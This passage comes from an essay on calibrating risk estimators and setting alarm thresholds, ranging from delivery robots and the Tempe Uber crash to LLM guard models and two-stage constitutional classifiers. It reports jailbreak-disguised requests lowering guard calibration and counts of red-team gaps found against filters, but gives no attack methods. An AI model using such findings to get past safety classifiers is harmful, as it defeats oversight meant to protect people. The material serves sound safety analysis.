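Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) add in *V-ECE* that the standard estimate of ECE tends to be too high and depends on the number of bands. A low ECE also doesn't prove that an estimator is useful. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that a constant prediction can look good merely because it matches the base rate. An estimator that gave every situation a risk of 1% would have no calibration error on the robot's data, but it couldn't distinguish a child at the kerb from an empty pavement.

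### Overconfidence and the direction of risk

Many calibration studies report confidence, the probability a model gives to the answer it favours. An overconfident model can estimate risk too low or too high. A risk estimate of 2% is a "safe" answer with 98% confidence, and an estimate of 98% is a "dangerous" answer with 98% confidence. If only 95% of each kind of answer is right, the model is overconfident by 3 points in both cases, but it underestimates the risk for "safe" answers (2% instead of 5%) and overestimates it for "dangerous" ones (98% instead of 95%).

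| | Favoured answer is "safe" | Favoured answer is "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Risk estimate too low | Risk estimate too high |
| Underconfident | Risk estimate too high | Risk estimate too low |

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) describes this pattern in models that predict whether a camera-controlled system, such as a racing car, will stay safe. Before correction, the predicted chances of staying safe were commonly too low when below 50% and too high when above it. Such a model overstates the danger in situations it considers dangerous and understates it in those it considers safe. Berta and colleagues can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, but an engineer still has to split the cases by whether the model predicts safe or unsafe to find out if it overstates or understates the risk.

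### Temperature scaling

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were much more confident than they were accurate, unlike the smaller networks of a decade earlier. Their remedy, temperature scaling, is still a standard correction. It converts each probability p to log odds, divides by a number T (the temperature), and converts the result back:

z = log(p/(1 − p)), corrected p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

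Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out cases. On a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, adjusting T alone cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

For an estimated risk of 1%, the logit z is −4.595. Dividing z by a temperature of 1.5 gives −3.063, which converts back to a risk of about 4.5%. A temperature above 1 moves every estimate towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it.

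| Original estimate | After T = 1.5 | After T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 94% |

Temperature scaling causes the largest relative changes in low estimates, where the robot makes its decisions. With a temperature of 1.5 and a threshold of 1%, the robot stops for anything that used to score above 0.1%. This is appropriate if the low estimates were ten times too low. But if the held-out data shows overconfidence mainly among estimates between 20% and 80%, as it might, a general correction adds a large, unintended margin for rare hazards. No single temperature can correct the robot's own table, where the lowest band was already accurate, the second needed doubling and the top needed halving.

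Temperature scaling can't fix an estimator that exaggerates every risk, as happens after oversampling hazards, because it never moves an estimate across 50%. Platt scaling can, because it shifts the log odds by a constant as well as scaling them. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, so it can raise estimates in one band and lower them in another, but it needs plenty of hazards in the bands that matter. Whichever method they use, engineers should redraw the reliability diagram around the decision threshold afterwards.

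### Newer models and changed conditions

Newer models may not share the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older model with an accuracy of 81.8% had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

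The researchers suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage where caution matters. For a risk estimator, that is true only when the favoured answer is "safe". When the favoured answer is "dangerous", underconfidence understates the risk, which could matter for a system that acts only when estimated risk exceeds a high threshold.

Correcting an underconfident model requires a temperature below 1, which lowers small risk estimates. At a temperature of 0.8, a risk estimate of 2% drops to about 0.8%, and the robot no longer stops for that hazard. The change is correct if the 2% was an overestimate, but it removes a safety margin that the robot may need when conditions change.

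Hekler and colleagues' next experiment shows how this can happen. They corrupted the photographs with 19 effects, such as fog, snow and motion blur, at five levels of severity. Confidence rose relative to accuracy as the images got worse. The older models became extremely overconfident, while the newer ones, which started out underconfident, became better calibrated. Temperatures fitted on clean images then made calibration worse. For a model called EVA, scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level and 3.4 points at the fifth. The more flexible corrections, including isotonic regression, also left EVA less well calibrated than no correction.

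*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar problem with satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 40.0% before and 40.3% after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with one that models its own uncertainty roughly halved the overconfidence.

These results don't establish which way a given robot will err. Hekler and colleagues also retrained some of the models on medical images and then corrupted the pictures of skin lesions. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error, but calibration error rose with classification error for every model, including the newer ones that had become better calibrated as ImageNet images got worse. The researchers attribute the ImageNet result mainly to training on vast numbers of similar photographs, which a company with a few thousand hazard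 recordings doesn't have. Engineers therefore need labelled cases from rain, darkness and ice, with a separate diagram for each. If they have none from ice, a correction fitted in dry weather doesn't justify removing a temporary margin there.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

A guard model is a language model that labels requests to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, as safe or harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for answers. Several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, which was more than their accuracy justified.

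The researchers also tested requests that attackers had disguised to get past safety measures. On these, the guard WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are harmful with the share of harmful cases that the guard flags. At that score, the guard can be wrong in at most about 13% of cases. If both figures describe the same predictions, overconfidence can therefore explain at most about 13 of the 34.9 points. The rest must come from answers that were right more often than their confidence implied. Where those answers were "harmful", the guard understated the risk, although the ECE alone would suggest the opposite.

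More recent guards still have large calibration errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards, including its own LLaDA-Guard, and found average ECEs between 8.75% and 25.77%. The results also show that guards with almost the same ECE can err in opposite directions. The third column below gives false alarms on a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The last column gives the F1 score on BeaverTails, a set of safe and harmful answers.

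| Guard | Average ECE | Harmless requests flagged | F1 on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 12% | 82% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.6% | 32% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 72% | 75% |

ShieldGemma rarely raised a false alarm, but its low F1 score suggests that it missed most of the harmful answers. Qwen3Guard caught far more but also flagged almost a third of the harmless requests, perhaps partly because the researchers ran it in its strict mode. An operator would have to lower ShieldGemma's threshold to reduce its misses, or raise Qwen3Guard's to reduce its false alarms.

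Extra training can improve calibration without making it good. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a training method that makes guard models less sensitive to wording and cuts the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%. Two sizes of Llama Guard 3 still had ECEs between 23% and 29% on BeaverTails.

A model that is well calibrated on a test set may also be poorly calibrated in deployment if harm is much rarer there. LLaDA-Guard calculates its probability as if safe and harmful texts were equally common. If only 1% of real requests are harmful, engineers have to divide the odds of harm by 99, which lowers a 90% estimate to about 8%.

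Some guards give scores too close to 0 or 1 to allow a sensible threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examines a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The guard's score was almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless cases, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. A simpler guard that gives its verdict directly had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%, and its scores were spread widely enough to set a threshold. Referring the less confident half of its cases elsewhere cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5% on the rest.

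### Setting a threshold from known hazards

If the operator's main concern is how many hazards the system misses, engineers can limit that share directly. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, changes only the threshold, so the route planner and everyone else still receive the original estimates. For a robot that either catches a hazard or misses it, the steps are:

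1. Collect n hazards that the model did not see in training, and record its risk estimate for each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, which should reflect the costs of the two errors.
3. For each possible threshold, count the hazards with estimates below it. These are the misses.
4. Use the highest threshold at which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target.

With 199 hazards and a target of 5%, the robot may miss 9, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. If the tenth-lowest estimate is 0.6%, the robot stops whenever the estimate is 0.6% or higher. With 19 hazards, it may miss none. With fewer than 19, even missing none isn't enough to meet the target, so the method uses its most cautious setting and the robot stops every time.

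| Known hazards | Misses allowed at a 5% target | Misses allowed at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No useful threshold | No useful threshold |
| 19 | 0 | No useful threshold |
| 199 | 9 | 1 |
| 999 | 49 | 9 |

The extra 1 accounts for the next hazard, whose estimate is not yet known. If that hazard comes from the same source as the 199 known ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all are ranked by estimate. The robot misses it only if it ranks among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

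This argument depends only on the order of the estimates. If the estimator halves every risk estimate, the threshold halves too and the robot makes the same stops. Temperature scaling doesn't change the stops either, as long as engineers apply it before choosing the threshold. The method therefore works with a badly calibrated estimator, although a poor ranking will lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

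Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover partial misses. If B is the largest possible loss in one case, the rule becomes

(total loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ target

They tested it on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, where the loss was the share of each polyp's area that the model missed. With 1,000 images for calibration and a target of 10%, the average loss on the remaining images was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

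### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of hazards that engineers might have collected, so a threshold chosen from any one set can exceed it. With 199 independent hazards and 9 allowed misses, there is a 46% chance that the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above 5%, and rates of 8% are possible. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the threshold meets the limit can allow at most 4 misses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes this stricter approach, which requires a threshold to pass a statistical test. It extends the idea to guards that give only a verdict. These guards have no score to adjust, so engineers have to search among differently worded instructions.

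Like the 95% target for the ensemble margin, the average miss rate can hide a dangerously high rate in one subgroup. For example, all 9 misses might involve children. Engineers can run the calculation separately for children and use the lower of the two thresholds, but this requires at least 19 hazards involving children.

The guarantee can fail under new conditions. Suppose 10% of next winter's hazards involve ice and the estimator misses all of them. The miss rate then rises from 5% to about 14.5%. If only the mix of situations has changed, and engineers know how it changed, they can reweight the known hazards to match. Reweighting can't help with a hazard that is missing from the collection. If the collection comes from the robot's own alarms, it leaves out the hazards that an earlier estimator missed. The hazards it does include will probably have high estimates, so the method will set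 the threshold too high for the missed ones.

The method also assumes that more caution never increases the loss. This is true when the loss counts missed hazards, but not always when it counts collisions, because a robot that stops halfway across a road may get hit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the actual loss can be almost as high as its maximum, whatever target is set.

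Engineers have to check whether the rate is a share of hazards or of all cases. *CORA* (2026) applies the same rule to an AI agent that operates a phone, but it limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, with an example target of 1%. If 1% of a robot's situations are dangerous, limiting harmful actions to slightly more than 1% of all actions would let it drive on every time. A 5% limit on missed hazards would allow harm in only 0.05% of all situations.

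Finally, limiting the miss rate does not limit false alarms. In the robot's first table, a 5% limit would require a threshold between 0.02 and 0.004, and the operator may decide that the reduction in misses doesn't justify the extra needless stops.

Engineers can reverse the method by calibrating on known safe cases and limiting false alarms. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConformalGuard* for a phishing filter that used the language model Claude Sonnet 4. False alarms fell from 4% to 0.8% of legitimate emails, but the share of phishing emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of emails are phishing, the change means about 314 fewer false alarms and 13 more misses per 10,000 emails. It is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

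### Limits on missed objects in driving

An object detector draws boxes around the cars and people in an image and gives each box a score. The program discards boxes that score below a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false detections but causes more missed objects. If a pedestrian's box is discarded, the car treats that spot as empty road. A high threshold can therefore be the less safe choice, even though discarding uncertain detections sounds careful.

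*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, by Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, lets the designer choose which error to limit. The designer can keep at least, say, 95% of the correct detections while removing as many false ones as possible, or remove at least 95% of the false detections and accept the loss of correct ones. The method then finds the best threshold on labelled images. It combines the detector's uncertainty about what an object is with its uncertainty about where it is, rather than relying on the score alone.

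The researchers trained a detector on two collections of driving images and also tested it on a third collection of unusual road scenes. Their method recognised 36% to 60% more of the detector's failures than conventional approaches did. Because the method can only remove boxes, it can't recover an object the detector missed.

They also calculated when removing detections is worthwhile. Suppose a detector makes 900 correct and 100 false detections and misses 100 objects. If the threshold removes 5% of the correct detections, it has to remove at least 55 of the false ones to keep the F1 score from falling. The detector would then miss 45 more objects and make 55 fewer false detections. F1 counts these errors equally, but if a miss is even 1.3 times as bad as a false detection, the change does more harm than good. A car that brakes for pedestrians therefore needs a much stricter limit on lost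 detections, and the researchers give 1% undetected objects as an example.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend the conformal method to detectors. They choose the score threshold first and then the margins around the boxes. The order matters because a wider margin can't help when an object has no box. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews such methods and finds that the guarantees of several cover only objects the detector has already found. In one study of railway signals, researchers fixed the score threshold at 0.3 and adjusted only the margins. Two of the three detectors then couldn't reach the target for missed signals, however large the margins were.

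## Setting alarm levels when people or vehicles must respond

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it. The delivery robot's brakes respond to every alarm, but a remote operator may not, especially if most of the earlier alarms were false. The threshold formula assumes an automatic response. When people have to respond, designers also need to know how many alarms a threshold will produce and how those people will respond to them.

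### How many alarms are real

Suppose the robot alerts an operator instead of stopping by itself. At a threshold of 0.02, its 10,000 situations produce 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms are real. An operator could easily conclude that the estimator is bad, even though it correctly classifies about 90% of the dangerous situations and 95% of the safe ones.

If the estimator's two error rates stay the same, the share of real alarms depends on the base rate:

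| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

The same robot could therefore seem reliable outside a busy school and useless on quiet streets. To make half of the alarms real at a base rate of 1%, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 5% of safe situations to about 0.9% without losing any hits.

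The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that set off an alarm (5% in this example). It is easily confused with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that are false (85%). An estimator with a low rate can still have a high ratio, and an operator who answers alarms all day notices the ratio.

### When trust affects the response

Catching more hazards can prevent less harm if false alarms make operators less likely to respond. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an estimator catches 90% of hazards but raises so many false alarms that operators respond to only 60% of its alarms. They then stop 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% of hazards. With a higher threshold, the estimator catches only 75% of hazards, but operators trust it more and respond to 90% of its alarms, so they stop 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% of hazards.

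The lower threshold would still stop more hazards if operators responded to more than 75% of its alarms. Lowering a threshold prevents more harm only if the detection rate rises by a larger factor than the response rate falls. Here the detection rate rises by a factor of 1.2, so the lower threshold prevents less harm if the response rate falls by more than a sixth.

This calculation assumes that operators ignore real alarms as often as false ones. If they can check the robot's camera in a second, most of the alarms they dismiss may be false, and a response rate of 60% could do little harm. False alarms can also make people respond late. In Carnation, Washington, which has a dam-failure siren, a resident told Nautilus that after so many false alarms she would wait to find out whether a new one was real. A one-minute delay may not matter if a parcel robot has already stopped, but it would if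 the robot is still moving.

### Alarms in hospitals

Alarm fatigue means responding more slowly, or not at all, after hearing too many alarms that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, looked for it by using video to observe 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which the patients' monitors sounded 5,070 alarms. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a patient's monitor had sounded in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one.

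Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but nurses may also respond late because they are busy with another patient or already know why a monitor keeps sounding. The researchers called for studies that take workload into account.

Learned estimators can add to the burden. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model that the medical-records company Epic sells for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

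Changing the threshold could not have fixed both problems, because the model ranked patients poorly. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and found many false alarms, but they did not measure how doctors responded, so their results don't show how the alarms affected care. The figures describe an earlier version of the model. Epic overhauled it in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

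### Tornado warnings and casualties

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the ratio varies across the country. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries in areas with higher and lower false-alarm ratios, using records from 1986 onward and controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more.

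This is some of the strongest evidence for the effect because it measures casualties rather than what people say they would do. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that their model left out. They also found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size, so on their estimates the weather service could not reduce casualties simply by issuing more or fewer warnings.

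Surveys give a different picture. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 residents of 12 southeastern states and matched their answers to five years of local warning records. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action after a warning, and it was not correlated with how common people thought false alarms were. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

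These results don't rule out an effect. The answers depend on people's memories and honesty. The average respondent also lived in a county where about 87% of warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived where all of them had been. The survey therefore mostly compares high false alarm ratios with very high ones, and can't show how people would respond if only a third of warnings were false.

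Earlier studies also disagree. Lim and colleagues describe a survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues (2015), in which the actual false alarm ratio predicted protective action but not people's own estimates of the ratio. In a study of winter weather warnings by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), lowering the ratio did not significantly change compliance. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the weather service, so raising the alarm threshold does not necessarily protect trust.

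Tornado forecasters have nevertheless begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their skill had not changed in recent years, but that this higher threshold caused them to miss more storms and give people less time to take cover.

A robot company therefore can't take a figure for lost trust from this research. It can instead compare how quickly its own operators respond after shifts with few false alarms and after shifts with many. Since real hazards are rare, the company can also mix recordings of known hazards into the alarms and count how many the operators catch. If the operators' responses hardly change with the number of false alarms, fatigue is no reason to raise the threshold.

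### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Designers sometimes deal with false alarms by making the system wait before it acts, as Uber's Advanced Technologies Group did in its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

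| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object, not in its path | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in its path | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in its path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in its path | Suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in its path | Audible alert and start of a gradual slowdown |

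The system detected her early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the system finally identified an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the person in the driver's seat could take over, but the system did not alert that person. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake hard. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

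The concern about needless braking was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many followed unnecessary braking. But the delay made safety depend on an attentive operator. The operator in this case looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up only about a second before impact. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

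People can fail to respond because a system seems too reliable, as well as because it raises too many false alarms. The NTSB attributed the Uber crash mainly to the operator's distraction, which it considered typical of people who supervise automation, and also blamed Uber for not guarding against this. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

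After the crash, Uber phased out the delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make an impact less severe. It kept Volvo's system switched on, put two people in each car again and added a camera that detects when the driver looks away. The new software also kept an object's history when its classification changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

A rough calculation suggests that removing only the delay would have reduced the impact speed only slightly. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. It hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber's settings limited how quickly braking force could build up, so immediate braking would have lowered the impact speed to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted later, immediate braking would have lowered it to about 23 mph. Uber's simulation of the new software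 predicted that the car would brake more than four seconds before impact and avoid the collision, mainly because the software recognised the pedestrian sooner.

One crash can show how a safeguard against false alarms may contribute to a death, but not how often that happens. To judge the one-second delay as a policy, Uber would also have needed to count the needless emergency stops it prevented and the harm they would have caused. After removing the delay, the company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then its cars were limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen at 45 mph on a busy road.

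### A braking rule that tests both errors

The US rule on automatic emergency braking sets requirements for both missed hazards and needless braking. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must warn its driver and then brake by itself in time to avoid hitting the obstacle. In one test, the car approaches a stationary car at up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver. Other tests, some in darkness, use mannequins in place of pedestrians.

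Two further tests, both at 80 km/h, check for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the braking the driver is already applying (1 g is about 9.8 m/s²). A system can therefore pass even if it brakes gently or gives a warning when it doesn't need to. This makes sense if a false warning does less harm than a sudden stop in traffic, but it lets the manufacturer decide how many false warnings to accept.

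A car that passes these two tests could still brake needlessly fairly often. By the rule of three, even 100 clean runs past a steel plate would show only that the car brakes needlessly on fewer than about 3% of such runs. The tests also take place in dry weather and away from bridges and overhead signs, which a sensor might mistake for obstacles. Most drivers will not be able to switch the system off permanently, so they will have to put up with any false alarms that remain.

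The rule is not yet in force for new cars and, as of August 2026, was due to apply to most manufacturers from September 2029. On 24 November, NHTSA, the road safety regulator, proposed moving that date to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that the cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

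The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), calls the extension an unnecessary delay that further endangers road users. Most new cars already have automatic braking, so the disagreement is about how well it must work. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026), 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

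If current systems can't pass both sets of tests, lowering the braking threshold may not help, because the car might avoid hitting the mannequin in the dark but then brake for the steel plate. Manufacturers would then need better sensors or estimators, which is a reason to give them more time. But each year of delay also allows any collisions the stricter rule would have prevented, so the case for delay depends on how much the systems are likely to improve by 2031.

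### Fewer misses without more false alarms

One improvement in breast cancer screening didn't come from moving a threshold. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. The trial randomly assigned each woman's images to two radiologists, the usual procedure, or to radiologists working with an AI system. The system scored each set of images for risk. Most sets then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

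Screening with AI reduced the share of cancers missed by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, without causing more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings. The tornado forecasters, by contrast, had reduced false alarms by accepting more misses.

The trial gives less certain evidence about the benefit to patients. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Finding more cancers at screening raises the detection rate even if some of them would never have caused harm. The trial also tested a whole procedure, so the improvement may come from the AI's scores, from how the procedure divided the radiologists' attention, or both.

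A better camera that let the robot catch 95 of the 100 hazards with the same 495 false alarms would prevent five more collisions. Lowering the threshold to 0.004 instead would prevent eight more, but add 1,485 false alarms.

### Warning, slowing and stopping

A system can respond to risk in stages. The robot could sound a warning at a low estimated risk, slow down at a higher one and stop at an even higher one. Each response needs its own threshold because the responses have different drawbacks and prevent different shares of collisions.

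The figures in this table are invented. A collision causes a loss of 100 units, and p is the probability of a collision if the robot drives on.

| Response | Cost of responding | Collisions prevented | Expected loss | Best when the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 0% | 100p | Below 0.17% |
| Warn | 0.05 | 30% | 0.05 + 70p | 0.17% to 0.63% |
| Slow down | 0.3 | 70% | 0.3 + 30p | 0.63% to 2.3% |
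| Stop | 1 | 100% | 1 | Above 2.3% |

Each threshold is the extra cost of the stronger response divided by the extra loss it would prevent in a dangerous situation. Slowing down costs 0.25 units more than warning and prevents another 40% of collisions, or 40 units of loss, so it becomes worthwhile at a risk of 0.25/40, or about 0.63%.

If the robot could only drive on or stop, the threshold for stopping would be 1%. At that risk, driving on and stopping each have an expected loss of 1 unit, while slowing down has an expected loss of 0.6. The additional options therefore let the robot respond to smaller risks and still stop less often. Slowing down also gives the camera more time to identify the object. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot at half speed needs only about a quarter of the distance to stop.

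The thresholds depend on how people react. If pedestrians get used to the beeping and the warning prevents only 10% of collisions, its expected loss becomes 0.05 + 90p. Warning is then never the best choice, and the robot should drive on at risks below about 0.43% and slow down above that. A company that keeps lowering the warning threshold because each beep does little harm could make pedestrians so used to the beeps that the warnings become worthless. Filters for AI models can also use intermediate responses, such as sending a doubtful request for a second check.

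The Tempe crash shows how much an early, mild response can achieve. The car was about 107 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 44 mph when it first detected her. Braking steadily at 2 m/s² from that moment would have stopped it in about 98 metres. That is roughly 0.2 g, gentle enough to pass the false-braking tests in the US rule. But the system then classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path, and a car that slowed like this for every such object would hold up traffic and might cause rear-end collisions. A briefer slowdown while the system was still changing its classification would have caused less disruption and risk, and left more room to brake.

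Uber could also have sounded the alert at the start of the one-second delay. A false alert to a trained operator does much less harm than a false emergency stop, so alerts should have a lower threshold. In this crash, the earlier alert would still have come only 1.2 seconds before impact, probably too late for the operator to do more than begin braking. Warnings therefore need a threshold low enough to give people time to react, and designers should measure how long real operators take to react when they are not expecting an alarm.

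## Filters that screen requests to AI models

AI companies use classifiers, such as the guard models described earlier, to block requests and answers that could help someone cause serious harm. These filters handle so many requests that even a tiny false-alarm rate affects many people. A filter blocks 3,800 of every million harmless requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, and 500 at a rate of 0.05%.

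As with the robot's alarms, most of the requests a filter stops may be harmless. If 20 requests in a million are dangerous, and the filter catches 19 of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it stops 26 harmless requests for each dangerous one. At a rate of 0.38%, it stops 200. An operator might accept either ratio for a filter that prevents biological attacks, but not for one that prevents insults.

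### Two generations of constitutional classifiers

Both rates come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

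*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the second generation of Constitutional Classifiers. In a shadow run on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05%. Some of that flagged traffic may have been dangerous, so the false-alarm rate could be lower. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation.

Raising the threshold would also have reduced refusals, but it would have caused more misses. The new system showed no sign of more misses in testing. People trying to get past the filters found 13 serious gaps in 695,000 attempts with the older design and one in 198,000 attempts with the new system. At the older rate, they would have expected to find about four in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that misses fell is therefore weaker than the evidence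 that refusals fell.

### A generous first check and a stricter second one

The new system screens in two stages. In an intermediate version, a small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one that used three times as much compute. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units on average, compared with 3 units if the larger one read every exchange.

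In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from numbers the model has already computed while handling the request. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. The second stage combines a probe's score with a separate classifier's score.

For the intermediate version, Cunningham and colleagues limited misses by setting the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known harmful examples. They limited false alarms by setting the second so that, running alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

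Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous. The first stage flags 99 of them, along with 100,000 harmless ones. The second stage clears 99.5% of those harmless requests and stops 94 of the dangerous ones. Users then see about 500 wrongful refusals instead of the 100,000 that the first stage alone would cause. The filter misses six dangerous requests, one at the first stage and five at the second.

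The threshold formula shows why the stages should differ. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 unit to running a second check, 1,000 to refusing a harmless request and 1,000,000 to answering a dangerous one. The second stage should refuse when the risk exceeds 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%. At the first stage, flagging a harmless request adds a loss of 1 unit for the check plus 5 for the 0.5% chance of a wrongful refusal. Flagging a dangerous one prevents about 95% of the harm, or 950,000 units. The first stage should therefore flag any request with a risk above about 6/950,000, or 0.0006%, which is roughly 160 times lower than the second stage's threshold.

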